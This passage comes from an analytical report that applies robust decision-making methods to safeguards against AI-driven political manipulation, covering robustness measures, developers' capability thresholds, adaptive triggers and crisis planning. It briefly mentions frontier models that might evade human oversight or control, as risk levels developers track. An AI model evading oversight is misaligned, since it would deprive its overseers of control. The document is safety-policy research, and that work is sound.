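| Average and peakedness | 9% | 45% | 24% | 40% | 47% |

How the measures combined results mattered most. Measures that average the results or take just one of them usually agreed with one another and disagreed with measures of shape, such as peakedness. Adelaide was an exception. Many of its plans fell short of demand in every year of their worst future, so Wald's rule scored them as equal.

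A study of influence safeguards could easily have the same problem. Suppose that in one future, everyone who runs manipulative campaigns moves to a model the developer doesn't control. If that is the worst future, all the developer's safeguards do about equally badly in it, and Wald's rule can separate them only by their cost. The rule would then favour doing nothing, even if a safeguard would prevent much harm in every other future.

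McPhail and colleagues also found that measures agree more when one plan consistently outperforms another. The message safeguard has a smaller loss than the reach safeguard in all of the eight worlds except HHH, so the choice between them depends on how much weight to give that world. The economist Leonid Hurwicz devised a rule that makes this weight explicit by averaging an option's best and worst results, with a chosen weight on the worst. Doing nothing ranks first if that weight is below about 5%, the message safeguard between 5% and 40%, and the reach safeguard above 40%.

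High agreement in the water studies doesn't guarantee high agreement on another problem. The average and the largest regret agreed on at least 89% of pairs in those studies, but they give different winners in the eight worlds. The comparison of rankings also leaves out the share of futures that meet a standard, so it doesn't test how much the choice of standard matters.

McPhail and colleagues suggest choosing a measure that suits the decision. If there is a hard limit, such as enough water for a city, they recommend counting the futures that stay within it. If the worry is paying for unneeded capacity, they recommend regret. For AI influence, a legal ceiling on harm would be a reason to use a standard, and a fear of restricting conversations needlessly would be a reason to use regret. Both concerns are reasonable, and different parties will have them. Kwakkel, Eker and Pruyt compared five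 measures on a European energy policy in *How robust is a robust policy* (2016). They advise using several measures and reporting the average separately from the spread. Reporting the spread across the eight worlds would show that the reach safeguard's loss stays between 0.202 and 0.425, while the message safeguard's loss runs from 0.054 to 0.650.

### Distance from a best guess

Info-gap decision theory, which Yakov Ben-Haim developed at the Technion in Israel, measures robustness differently. Technion's *Info-gap Theory of Decision* puts the question as how far the data and models can be wrong while the chosen action still gives an adequate result. The analyst starts with a best guess and moves away from it in every direction until the option first fails:

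$$\hat{\alpha}_i = \max\{\alpha \ge 0 : L_i(u) \le t \ \text{ for every } u \text{ within distance } \alpha \text{ of the best guess}\}$$

Here *u* is a complete set of values for the uncertain factors. The measure reflects a wish to keep the largest possible margin for error around people's current beliefs.

To apply it to the illustrative example, suppose the best guesses are 5% for reach, 4% for effect and 0.5 for persistence, so the estimated harm is 0.10% of the electorate. All three factors may then exceed their best guesses by the same percentage.

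| Standard for loss (illustrative) | No safeguard | Message safeguard | Reach safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 30% | 62% | 10% |
| 0.30 | 44% | 84% | 88% |

With the message safeguard and a standard of 0.22, all three factors can be 62% higher than the guess before the loss exceeds the standard. If the standard rises to 0.30, the reach safeguard moves from last place to first. Info-gap analysts can plot each safeguard's margin for every standard to show where the curves cross.

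Conservation biologists, engineers and economists have used the method, but the mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has attacked it for years, partly for a lack of originality. His 2007 paper proves that info-gap is a special case of Wald's rule, although Ben-Haim presented it as radically different from all existing theories of decision under uncertainty. In Sniedovich's version, the decision maker picks an option and a distance *α*, and nature then picks the worst values within that distance. The decision maker scores *α* if the option still meets the standard, and 0 if it does not. The option with the best worst-case score is therefore the one with the largest safe distance, which is the option info-gap selects.

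Ben-Haim replies that info-gap is not a worst-case analysis, because it looks for an adequate outcome rather than the best one. If a factor has no upper limit, there may be no worst case to analyse. His reply describes how practitioners use the method, but it does not refute the proof, which requires a worst case only within each distance from the estimate.

Sniedovich's objection to the method's local character is more damaging. In *A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory* (2010), he equates info-gap with an older tool, the radius of stability, which measures how much disturbance a system can take around a known operating point. In *Debunking Info-Gap decision theory*, on his website, he calls such a tool unsuitable when the estimate is poor, the range of possibilities is vast, and there are no likelihoods. The search stops at the failure nearest the estimate, so nothing beyond it affects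 the score. An option that fails only in one small region close to the estimate would score worse than an option that works only near the estimate.

In the illustrative example, the message safeguard's margin of 62% covers reach up to 8.1%. The high value of reach is 20%, so the measure leaves out most of the range that worries people. McPhail and colleagues leave info-gap out of their comparison for the same reason. They also object that it assumes uncertainty grows at the same rate for every factor. This assumption fits AI persuasion poorly, because experiments give some idea of a conversation's effect but hardly any of its reach.

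The method's defenders answer that a poor estimate may still be the best one available, and that knowing how wrong it can be is useful. Measures that cover the whole range also depend on where the analyst sets its limits. Reach, effect and persistence cannot exceed 100%, but a worst case with all three at 100% would be absurd, so the analyst has to choose lower limits. The dispute has continued. Ben-Haim wrote a chapter on info-gap for the 2019 book on deep uncertainty, and Sniedovich criticised it in *Review 2-2022* (2022).

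For safeguards, Sniedovich has the better case. Nobody has a good estimate of reach, and a margin around a bad estimate could give false comfort. Info-gap is more defensible as a check on a single well-measured factor. For example, a developer that has tested its own model on thousands of volunteers could reasonably use it to ask how far off that result can be before a safeguard fails.

### Searching with several goals at once

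So far the analysts have compared options that people had already proposed. Many-objective RDM also uses a computer to search for new ones, and it keeps several goals separate. An evolutionary algorithm starts with a random set of policies, runs them through the model, keeps the best, and combines and alters their features to create new candidates. After many rounds, it returns a trade-off set, made up of the policies that no other policy it found beats on every goal.

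The illustrative example can show such a set with only two goals, low harm in the worst world and low cost. The table adds two options. One is a half-strength reach safeguard, which cuts reach half as much at half the cost. The other combines both full safeguards, assuming that their costs add up and neither interferes with the other.

| Option (illustrative) | Harm in HHH | Cost | In the trade-off set? |
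|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 1.50 | 0 | Yes |
| Message safeguard | 0.60 | 0.05 | Yes |
| Half-strength reach safeguard | 0.86 | 0.10 | No |
| Reach safeguard | 0.23 | 0.20 | Yes |
| Both safeguards | 0.09 | 0.25 | Yes |

The half-strength safeguard can be ruled out because the message safeguard results in less harm at a lower cost. Among the rest, the choice depends on how much cost the parties will accept. The first 0.05 of cost reduces the harm by 0.90, and the next 0.15 reduces it by only about 0.38 more. Using both safeguards gives a worst loss of 0.34, lower than the reach safeguard's 0.425. A developer that considered only the original three options would have missed this combination.

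A real search on influence would divide "cost" into separate goals, since people disagree about its parts. The goals might be to reduce manipulation, keep useful persuasion, protect free expression and limit spending. A safeguard can affect useful persuasion and free expression differently. In the example, the message safeguard blocks no conversations but weakens honest arguments as well as dishonest ones, while the reach safeguard prevents 85% of conversations and leaves the rest at full strength. A civil liberties group might strongly prefer the message safeguard, but a health ministry that relies on persuasive conversations could lose a lot under either. As more goals are added, fewer policies beat others on every goal, so the trade-off set may grow too large to discuss unless it is narrowed.

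Researchers also have to decide which futures to search over. The Lake Como researchers optimized their 19 policies for the historical climate, and a later analysis tested them in 28 possible future climates. Searching under one climate is quick, but a policy that suits the past may do badly in the future, and the search may discard a policy that would have been robust. In many-objective robust optimization, which produced the plans for the Waas, the search scores each candidate on its robustness across many futures. The analyst therefore has to choose a robustness measure for each goal before the search begins, and that choice has the consequences described above.

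Robust optimization also takes far more computation. Testing 1,000 candidate policies in 1,000 futures requires a million runs, or almost 12 days at one second per run.

*Managing Uncertainties in Mobility Policy* (Evans, 2025), a master's thesis from Delft, applied robust optimization to Dutch rail fares. It compared policies across thousands of modeled futures on passenger numbers, revenue, carbon emissions and capacity. Free travel filled the trains and cut emissions but lost too much money, while high fares protected revenue but did worse on ridership and emissions. Mixed policies did better, such as a cheap flat-rate pass with a small rush-hour surcharge. No fixed policy stayed best until 2070, so Evans recommends changing fares as conditions change. Safeguards may follow a similar pattern, with partial limits at busy times, such as the weeks before a vote, doing better than either a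 ban or no limits, but the rail results are not evidence for this.

### Optimizing for one opinion

Two papers from 2026 optimize interventions in simulated public opinion, and both differ from RDM. *Robust Opinion Maximization* (Theologis, Terzi and colleagues, 2026) looks for the way to raise average support for a position when nobody knows exactly what people privately think.

In their model, each person *i* has a fixed private opinion *s<sub>i</sub>* between 0 and 1, and expresses an opinion *z<sub>i</sub>* that mixes it with the opinions of others:

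$$z_i = a_i s_i + (1-a_i)\sum_j w_{ij} z_j$$

The weight *w<sub>ij</sub>* is how much attention person *i* pays to person *j*, and *a<sub>i</sub>* is the person's stubbornness. The planner's lever is stubbornness, making some people more assertive and others more receptive to their contacts. This changes each person's share of influence *q<sub>i</sub>* on the average opinion. The planner maximizes the average in the worst case that a set *U* of possible private opinions allows:

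$$\max_{q}\ \min_{\hat{s}\in U}\ \sum_i q_i \hat{s}_i$$

If the private opinions are known exactly, the best plan gives all the influence to the strongest supporter. Suppose three people have opinions of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5, but an unknown one of them may really be at 0. Relying on the strongest supporter then has a worst case of 0. The robust plan gives the three people 24%, 29% and 47% of the influence, so that each contributes equally, and its worst case is 0.47. When the possible errors become very large, the best plan again relies on one person, but now it is the person with the most dependable opinion.

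Theologis and colleagues tested the method on four real online networks, the largest with 1.3 million users. Even the harder version, which limits intervention, took only about seven to eight minutes to solve. On the network they report in most detail, the robust plan consistently beat the plan that ignored uncertainty, and it still came close to the highest possible average when there was no error. However, the private opinions were random numbers spread evenly from 0 to 1, so about 320 of that network's 32,223 users would start above 0.99. With that many strong supporters, spreading influence among them lowers the average very little. It would lower the average more in a population with few strong supporters.

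This is robust optimization with a single goal and a single model. It assumes the network and the rule of influence are known, and guards only against bounded errors in the estimate of private opinions. An RDM study would also vary the rule, for instance by letting people retreat from distant views, and would describe the futures in which the plan fails. The objective also doesn't distinguish manipulation from honest persuasion. A platform that quietly made millions of people more receptive to a chosen few would be doing something close to what influence safeguards are meant to prevent, though Theologis and colleagues call changes in stubbornness a feasible and non-intrusive intervention. They also prove that, in a network where everyone is connected, adjusting people's stubbornness can produce any distribution of influence. A safeguard study could use the method to model a capable adversary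 who also plans for uncertainty.

### Learning when to intervene

The other paper, *Integration of Deep Reinforcement Learning and Agent-based Simulation* (Lomasto, Camoia and colleagues, 2026), describes a program trained to limit false news in a simulated network of 100 people. It appeared online in April 2026 but is a preliminary version of a 2025 journal article. A fifth of the people belong to an echo chamber where the false story starts. The others adopt an opinion when a large enough share of their contacts holds it, and a lower threshold makes them more gullible.

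At regular intervals, the program chooses to issue a warning, repeat true news to selected people, make some well-connected people believe the true story permanently, or only observe. It learns by trial and error, earning a higher reward when the share of people who believe the false story does not grow. Lomasto and colleagues count the false story as viral if more than half the population believes it, and they ran each setting 300 times. For the most gullible population, the program had to act every two steps to bring the average share of viral runs below half. For the moderately gullible population, acting every five steps was enough, and the least gullible population needed no intervention.

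Varying gullibility and the isolation of the echo chamber resembles a small exploratory ensemble, but the learning differs from RDM. The program is trained to maximize its reward in the simulation, and the reward includes no penalty for issuing warnings or fixing people's opinions. The program also always identifies the false story correctly, so it never suppresses a true one. The training therefore does nothing to discourage intervention or to protect useful persuasion and free expression. Analysts could repair some of this by adding penalties to the reward, but they would then have to agree on weights for goals that RDM would keep separate.

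A learned strategy could still be a candidate in an RDM study. Analysts would freeze it after training, run it alongside simpler safeguards in futures not used in its training, and record the results for each goal separately. It might do well, since it can respond to events during a run, while the message and reach safeguards stay fixed. It might also fail badly if people in some futures distrust warnings, or if the false and true stories are hard to tell apart.

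## Capability thresholds and safeguards that change on a trigger

The message and reach safeguards in the illustrative example start on the first day and never change. For severe risks, AI developers usually set a capability threshold instead. They name a level of ability, test new models against it, and add safeguards when a model reaches that level. This is a policy with a trigger, so analysts can run it through an ensemble like any other policy.

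### Manipulation thresholds in 2026

Under version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation when it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this can reasonably be expected to cause severe harm, compared with a world without generative AI. Before releasing such a model to the public, Google has to show in a safety case (a structured argument with evidence) that its safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

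*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) introduced this level in September 2025, and Google still labels it exploratory. In April 2026 Google added lower "tracked" levels, meant to catch significant harm before it becomes severe. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and another covers models that might evade human control, but none covers manipulation. Version 3.1 of the framework was still the latest on Google DeepMind's list in July 2026. In the safety report for Gemini 4 Argon, released in September 2026, Google names three levels and says it cannot rule out that the model is approaching them. These concern cyberattacks, biological weapons and evading oversight, according to the blogger thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*.

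Google also sets "alert thresholds", which a model is supposed to reach before it reaches a critical level. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a study with 610 participants that compared people who talked to a manipulative version of the model with people who read flashcards. The model had more influence than the flashcards on most measures, but not detectably more than its predecessor. Google concluded that the results did not come near the alert threshold.

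The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) also covers manipulation. Developers can sign the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models have to assess four named risks, one of which is the use of a model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. They are expected to define measurable risk tiers where suitable, but they decide where the tiers lie.

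Other developers differ on whether to have a threshold. OpenAI rated its models for persuasion before release until April 2025, when it chose to watch for manipulation after release instead, according to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*. Anthropic left persuasion out of the thresholds in the 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy because it thought the capability was not yet understood well enough. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists harmful manipulation among the dangerous capabilities the company assesses under its framework.

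### The reasoning behind the levels

For cyberattacks, Google studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the past 15 years. It divided each into stages, asked specialists what each stage had cost, and estimated how much of the work AI could take over. For manipulation, it counted harmful outcomes but not the wrong done to a person's reasoning. Its own experts chose the settings where severe harm seemed least unlikely. The text of the Gemini 3 Pro report does not estimate how many people a model would have to influence for the harm to be severe, or give the result that would trigger the alert.

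Some of this is unavoidable because there is no set of past manipulation disasters to study, but it leaves outsiders unable to tell whether the level is too high or too low. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a staff member of the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the tracked levels but finds Google could better justify its choice of them.

Google says it recommends only moderate security against theft of a manipulative model because it expects the harm to develop slowly and society to be able to defend itself. When OpenAI dropped persuasion from its thresholds, it made the related argument that many of the risks need solutions at the level of society. Both arguments depend on someone noticing the harm in time, but a campaign in the last two weeks before a vote could be over before society responded.

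Google's process also considers exposure late. Google weighs the size of the release, the strength of the safeguards and the availability of similar models when it decides whether to accept the remaining risk, but only for a model that has reached a capability level. It treats a model below every level as acceptable. In the illustrative world HLH, each conversation has an effect of only 2%, but so many people have one that the harm exceeds the limit. A developer with a threshold of 5% would release that model without further safeguards. Google's main test measures only the effect on participants, though Google could reply that its definition of the level includes severe harm, so its experts can consider exposure when they judge whether a model has reached it.

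Comparing a model with other companies' models can also miss the harm they cause together. Google reasons that if similar models with weak safeguards are already public, its own release probably adds little risk. That is sensible if the same users would otherwise use a rival's model. But suppose five developers each reach a different 4% of the electorate with a model that has an effect of 5% and a persistence of 0.75. Each causes harm of 0.15%, within the 0.25% limit, but together they cause 0.75%.

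### Testing a threshold in the eight worlds

In the illustrative example, harm is reach times effect times persistence, so the effect at which harm reaches the limit is

$$e^{*} = \frac{0.25\%}{r \times p}$$

The table gives this value for each combination of reach and persistence. The effect is what a developer would measure before adding any safeguard.

| Reach and persistence (illustrative) | No safeguard | Message safeguard | Reach safeguard |
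|---|---|---|---|
| Both high | 1.7% | 4.2% | 11.1% |
| High reach, low persistence | 5% | 12.5% | 33.3% |
| Low reach, high persistence | 16.7% | 41.7% | None |
| Both low | 50% | None | None |

"None" means that harm would stay within the limit even if every conversation changed someone's choice.

With no safeguard, the highest threshold is thirty times the lowest. The simulation runs give no basis for choosing among them, because the choice depends on how many people will use the AI model and how long they will keep their new opinions. It also depends on the limit, which is a value judgment. If the parties doubled the limit to 0.50%, every threshold would double too.

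An ensemble can therefore test a proposed threshold but cannot produce one. Suppose a developer proposes 5%. A model with an effect of 4.9% would pass, but if reach and persistence were both high, it would change the choices of 0.74% of the electorate, about three times the limit. If both were low, a model with an effect of 5.1% would trigger the safeguards while doing about a tenth of the harm the limit allows. The test shows the developer what it would have to assume about reach and persistence to defend 5%.

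The right threshold also depends on the safeguards in place. With the reach safeguard, the strictest value rises from 1.7% to 11.1%, which is above the highest effect in the example. A developer that limits political conversations could reasonably accept a more persuasive model, but it should lower the threshold if it removes the limit. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot enforce that limit, so it should use the strictest value from the first column.

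A single number for "manipulation" would also hide the differences that DeepMind found between finance and health. DeepMind has released its study materials (King 2026, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*), so other developers could at least run the same tests and compare results.

### False alarms and missed alarms

A threshold can give a false alarm, leading the developer to restrict a model that would have done little harm, or it can miss a model that does a lot of harm. In the eight worlds, the effect is either 2% or 10%, so a threshold on effect can give only three results.

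| Threshold on effect (illustrative) | Failures caught | Failures missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2% | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Between 2% and 10% | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Above 10% | 0 | 3 | 0 |

A very low threshold catches every failure, but only because it triggers in every world. A threshold on reach would do better, giving a false alarm only in HLL, but a developer can't measure reach before release.

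Measurement error adds to the problem. The Gemini 3 Pro test had 421 people in the manipulative-model group and 189 in the flashcard group. If about 5% of each group changed a decision, the margin of error on the difference would be around 3.7 percentage points, more than twice the strictest threshold in the example. Reducing the margin to half that threshold would require about 5,000 people in each group. A developer can run a test that large for a major release, but probably not for every update.

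The parties have to decide whether false alarms or missed alarms are worse. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) cites the consequences of both as a reason companies avoid precise triggers. False alarms damage the system's credibility and create pressure to relax it, while missed alarms let harm build up undetected. A company that keeps its threshold vague can adjust it later without admitting a mistake.

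Disagreement about a threshold can also discourage cooperation. Mengesha cites economic experiments in which players together had to contribute enough money to avoid a simulated climate disaster. When they did not know where the danger point was, contributions collapsed, even though the players preferred to cooperate and understood what they could lose. AI developers are in a similar position if each doubts that the others will act, and they can also lose customers to a rival that does nothing.

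Robert Lempert and Myles Collins studied decisions near an unknown threshold in *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses* (2007). In their simulation, people benefit from activities that pollute a lake, but beyond some unknown amount of pollution the lake turns murky with algae and may not recover. They compared the plan with the highest expected value, a precautionary plan, and plans chosen using three definitions of robustness, which led to similar choices. Under the first definition, a robust plan gives up some performance to depend less on its assumptions. Under the second, it produces acceptable results in many futures, and under the third, it keeps options open. Lempert and Collins concluded that a robust strategy may be preferable to an optimal one when uncertainty is deep enough and the decision maker has a rich enough set of options.

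People chose the 0.25% limit in the eight worlds, unlike the lake's tipping point, which is natural. Slightly exceeding the limit is only slightly worse than just meeting it. However, some of the opinion models described earlier have sudden jumps, and if real populations behave like that, a late alarm would be much more harmful. Lempert and Collins's condition about options applies whether or not populations have such jumps. So far, the developer in the example has had to choose one safeguard and keep it.

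### Plans with prepared changes

Dynamic adaptive planning, which Warren Walker and colleagues proposed in the early 2000s, adds options by preparing changes in advance. Planners usually follow five steps.

1. Choose a basic plan and define what would count as success.
2. List the assumptions that the plan relies on and the ways in which it could fail.
3. Act now against the failures that seem likely.
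4. For the others, choose something to monitor (a signpost), the value that calls for action (a trigger), and the action itself.
5. Start the plan and keep watching. If events go beyond anything the planners prepared for, start again from the first step.

Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues developed a related method in *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways* (2013) and applied it to water management in the Rhine delta. They observe that every action stops meeting its goal if conditions change enough. A dike built for half a metre of sea-level rise works until the sea has risen by half a metre. Nobody knows when that will happen, but planners can work out which actions would still be available then. They draw the possible sequences of actions on a diagram like a metro map, where each line is an action and each station is a chance to switch to another. Some lines are dead ends, meaning that no other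 action is available once that one stops working.

The trigger has to come well before failure. If it takes two years to detect a change, three to agree on a response and ten to build it, the trigger must fire at least fifteen years before the old defences become inadequate.

The Dutch Delta Programme, a national effort since 2010 to protect against floods and water shortages, plans in this way. One of its problems is the IJsselmeer, a large freshwater lake behind a dam. Surplus water drains from the lake into the sea at low tide, but as the sea rises, there will be less time each day for it to drain. In 2008 a government committee recommended raising the lake by up to 1.5 metres, a huge and costly commitment based on one forecast. In 2014 the Delta Programme decided to keep the winter level unchanged until 2050, add pumps to the dam, and keep open the option of raising the lake slightly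 later. That option has to be protected, because if towns build on low ground along the shore in the meantime, raising the lake may become impractical. There would then be no fallback if the sea rose faster than the pumps could handle.

The programme can review its main decisions every six years because sea level is easy to measure and changes slowly. Some signposts are harder to use. People care about how often severe floods happen, but flood frequency is a poor trigger. If a once-in-a-century flood became twice as common, it could take many decades of records to notice. An election that AI has swung is also a poor trigger, because by the time anyone can prove it, the safeguard would come too late.

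### An adaptive safeguard in the eight worlds

Suppose the developer in the illustrative example starts with the message safeguard and replaces it with the reach safeguard if measured reach passes 10% of the electorate. The developer then switches in the four high-reach worlds and keeps the message safeguard in the four low-reach worlds.

If the signal is correct and early, the plan's average loss is 0.182, the same as for the message safeguard alone. Its largest regret is 0.125, compared with 0.225 for the message safeguard and 0.192 for the reach safeguard. The plan avoids the worst mistake of each safeguard, which is doing too little in HHH or too much in LLL.

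Its largest regret is in HLL, where the switch isn't worthwhile. The reach safeguard costs 0.15 more than the message safeguard, and it prevents enough extra harm to justify the difference only if harm without any safeguard would exceed 0.6% of the electorate. Of the eight worlds, only HHH exceeds that threshold. A better rule is to switch only if reach is above 10% and the effect measured in tests is above 5%. Under this rule, the developer keeps the message safeguard in HLL and HLH.

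| Rule and signal (illustrative) | Average loss | Largest regret | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch on reach, signal correct | 0.182 | 0.125 | HLL |
| Switch on reach, signal never fires | 0.182 | 0.225 | HHH |
| Switch on reach, signal always fires | 0.250 | 0.192 | LLL |
| Switch on reach and effect, both signals correct | 0.157 | 0.044 | LLL |

The capability test was a poor trigger by itself, but it is useful when combined with a measurement of reach. If the reach signal never fires, the developer uses the message safeguard in every world, and if it always fires, the developer uses the reach safeguard in every world. Either error cancels the reduction in regret, as the second and third rows show.

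These figures all assume, generously, that the developer switches safeguards before the conversations begin. Suppose instead that conversations are spread evenly over the 20 weeks before the vote. In the high-reach worlds, another 1% of the electorate then talks to the model each week. If the developer waits until 10% of the electorate has done so, the switch comes after ten weeks, and half of the conversations in HHH take place under the weaker safeguard. Total harm in that world is 0.41%, well over the limit. To stay within the limit, the reach safeguard has to be working within about nine days of the first conversations.

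The developer therefore has to project the total from first-week use instead of waiting for the count to reach 10%. In that week, 1% of the electorate has used the model in a high-reach world and 0.1% in a low-reach one. Relying on this projection leaves about two days to make the switch. The projection will be too low if use starts low and surges in the last two weeks.

The deadline is much easier to meet if the developer keeps the message safeguard when adding the reach safeguard, instead of replacing one with the other. Harm in HHH then stays within the limit as long as the addition comes within about six weeks, at an extra cost of 0.05. Analysts who tested only fixed combinations of safeguards would have no reason to notice this advantage, because it comes from the delay in reacting.

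Preparation also affects whether a developer can meet the deadline. A developer that has already built the reach safeguard and tested it on a small share of accounts could turn it on in hours. One that starts writing the software when the trigger fires would probably miss the nine-day deadline, and might miss the six-week one.

### Signposts for AI influence

The example assumes that the developer can observe reach. The table lists possible signposts for a real system, with rough estimates of how long each would take to show a change.

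| Signpost | Who can observe it | Likely delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts with long political conversations | The developer | Days | Misses other companies' models and copies that people run themselves |
| How readily a model tries to persuade | Anyone with access to the model | Weeks after release | Counts attempts, not success |
| Effect on volunteers | Developers, academics, government institutes | Weeks to months | Volunteers have agreed to take part |
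| Coordinated campaigns | Developers and social media platforms | Weeks to months | Covers only the campaigns that somebody finds |
| How long the effect lasts | Researchers who can question people again | Months | Often arrives after the vote |
| Votes that AI changed | Nobody directly | After the vote | Surveys can't easily separate AI from other causes |

The fastest signpost, the number of political conversations, also relies on the most private data. The developer already has the conversations on its servers, but it needs software that reads them to count the political ones. A civil liberties group may object to this monitoring even if the reach safeguard never comes into force. If so, analysts should include the objection among the disadvantages of the adaptive plan.

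Independent groups can detect changes in how readily models try to persuade from one generation to the next, without the developers' cooperation. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, the research organisation FAR.AI repeated its earlier test on newer models. In the first test, in August 2025, four leading models tried to persuade almost every time on controversial and conspiratorial topics. In the repeat, the GPT and Claude models had improved and Gemini had become worse.

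But how often a model attempts manipulation is a weak guide to how much it influences people, as in DeepMind's experiments. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, yet Google found no evidence that it influenced people more. If the goal is to limit changed votes, a rise in attempts is better used as a reason to run a trial with volunteers than as a trigger for safeguards by itself.

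Persistence may be the hardest of the three factors to monitor. The developer can measure the effect in advance and watch reach as it grows, but it has to wait to learn how much of the effect lasts until the vote. A cautious plan would assume the high value for persistence throughout and leave persistence out of the trigger.

A regulator has less information than a developer. It could require companies to report how many long political conversations users have with their models each week, ideally in a common format so that it can add up the figures. This would address the case of five developers who are each within the limit, since only the regulator would see their total. But a regulator would react more slowly than a developer. If changing a rule takes a year, the regulator has to agree on the rule and its trigger long before an election campaign, leaving only the number to be filled in.

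Monitoring also needs steady funding. Mengesha warns that without it, live indicators become occasional check-ins that give no early warning. Funding for election monitoring is tempting to cut because a team that watches political conversations has little to do for most of a four-year cycle.

### Preparing the response

A trigger is only useful if someone acts on it, and when influence is spread across several companies, no single actor can do enough. Mengesha accepts that developers already use triggers, but objects that these are internal and mostly technical, and that companies reveal little about how they would turn a warning into a decision. If one company restricts political conversations during a campaign, a rival doesn't know whether to expect many new users or a request to do the same.

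Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, maintained by a public authority. An independent panel would write a set of scenarios. Developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do, and what resources they have set aside. The authority would compare the plans, look for gaps and incompatible responses, and test the plans in exercises. A company with a good plan might get lighter regulation or access to public computing power. A company could also post a bond, which it would lose if its trigger fired and it failed to act.

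The registry would partly resolve some of the uncertainties outside a developer's control. An analyst modeling the reach safeguard now has to guess how many users will leave for another company's model and how that company will respond. With filed plans, the analyst could at least simulate the response the company has promised, along with futures in which it breaks that promise.

Mengesha admits that organisations might file plans they have neither the ability nor the intention to carry out, and that people might mistake a filed plan for real preparation. The bond helps with broken promises only if an outsider can tell that the trigger has fired. When the trigger depends on reach, usually only the company that would lose the bond knows the figure, so a registry for influence would need some right to audit it.

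Another problem is that some triggers loosen safeguards. Mengesha notes that Anthropic has reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a threshold without them. This keeps a careful company from falling behind, but if several companies adopt the same rule, one careless release could lead them all to lower their safeguards. Analysts could test this by adding the companies' rules to the model and looking for futures in which one company's loosening triggers another's.

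In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) discuss what governments should be able to do in an AI crisis. They use "capability" to mean something a government can do to a target, such as contain a model's deployment. They worry that governments prepare for whichever crisis seems most likely. The UK's national risk register put an influenza pandemic at the top from 2008 to 2020, and the preparations did not allow for a disease that spreads through people without symptoms, as COVID-19 did. In the United States, 12 of the 15 national planning scenarios involved terrorism.

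Their alternative borrows from RDM. For each type of crisis, they choose three yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone intends the harm, and collect scenarios for the possible combinations of answers. For each scenario, raters judge whether each government capability would be useful, whether a government could improvise it in time and whether anything could replace it. They then score how well it would work and its side effects. A government can apply different decision rules to the same ratings, much as analysts can apply several robustness measures to one ensemble.

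In this small pilot, the team rated 13 of 65 capabilities across 28 scenarios, with at most two ratings each, and considers the results tentative. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule. The exception was a rule that counted only actions capable of stopping the crisis outright. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualified in only 4% of scenarios, while containing the deployment of a model qualified in 32%. The team judged that a government could not improvise most of the 13 capabilities once a crisis had begun. If that also holds for influence, a government would need to decide which agency is in charge before it has evidence of a manipulated election.

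The pilot's four types of crisis are loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. None of them concerns manipulation. Mengesha and colleagues preferred types with a clear triggering event or tangible harm, because these make it easier to say when a crisis begins. They also acknowledge that their method shows what a government should have ready, but not when to invest in it. Anyone who extended the method to influence would need to define both when the crisis starts and what should trigger investment. Slow manipulation has no obvious starting point, as a flood does, so someone would have to choose the number of persuaded voters, or of political conversations per week, at which it becomes an emergency.

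## What a robust result proves, and whether the method improves decisions

In the illustrative eight-world example, the reach safeguard keeps harm within the 0.25% limit in every world. The developer can truthfully say that the safeguard passed every test, but not that it will keep AI influence within the limit, because the result holds only for the model, ranges and standard that the analysts tried.

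An accurate claim would be that harm stays within 0.25% of the electorate if harm equals reach times effect times persistence, if those factors are at most 20%, 10% and 0.75 respectively, and if the safeguard cuts reach to 15% of its original value. The margin is small because harm in HHH is 0.225%. The safeguard would fail there if original reach were 23% instead of 20%, if it cut reach only to 17% of its original value, or if the parties lowered the limit to 0.20%.

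Eight runs cover all the values in between only because the formula is simple. Harm rises with each factor, so nothing inside the ranges can be worse than HHH. In a simulation where opinions tip suddenly, a combination inside the ranges could be worse than all eight runs. Random sampling could miss it too. If 0.3% of the simulation's futures led to failure, 1,000 random draws would miss all of them about 5% of the time.

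Analysts can reduce this risk by looking for counterexamples. *Tough enough?*, by the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), describes how Robalino and Lempert did this in their study of carbon taxes and technology subsidies. To keep the comparison manageable, they first varied only the five inputs that mattered most to the decision and held the others at their average values. They then searched the full range of inputs for futures that contradicted the recommendation.

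### Plausible ranges and hidden probabilities

RDM analysts have to choose a range for each factor, and in doing so they treat everything outside it as too unlikely to matter, even though they often say they can work without probabilities.

Suppose someone persuades the analysts in the example to cap high reach at 3% of the electorate instead of 20%. The largest harm is then 3% × 10% × 0.75 = 0.225%, so no world fails even without a safeguard. The reach safeguard also goes from having the smallest worst loss of the three original options to having the largest, 0.234, compared with 0.225 for doing nothing and 0.140 for the message safeguard. No experiment favours 20% over 3%. Whoever chose 20% judged it likely enough to worry about, without estimating its probability.

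Analysts can answer much of this objection by reporting where a policy starts to fail. Without a safeguard, that point is the 3.3% reach calculated earlier, and it doesn't depend on the upper limit chosen for reach. The parties can then argue about whether reach could plausibly pass 3.3%, which is easier than agreeing on a probability for every possible reach. They still have to judge likelihood, and the 3.3% depends on the upper limits for the other two factors.

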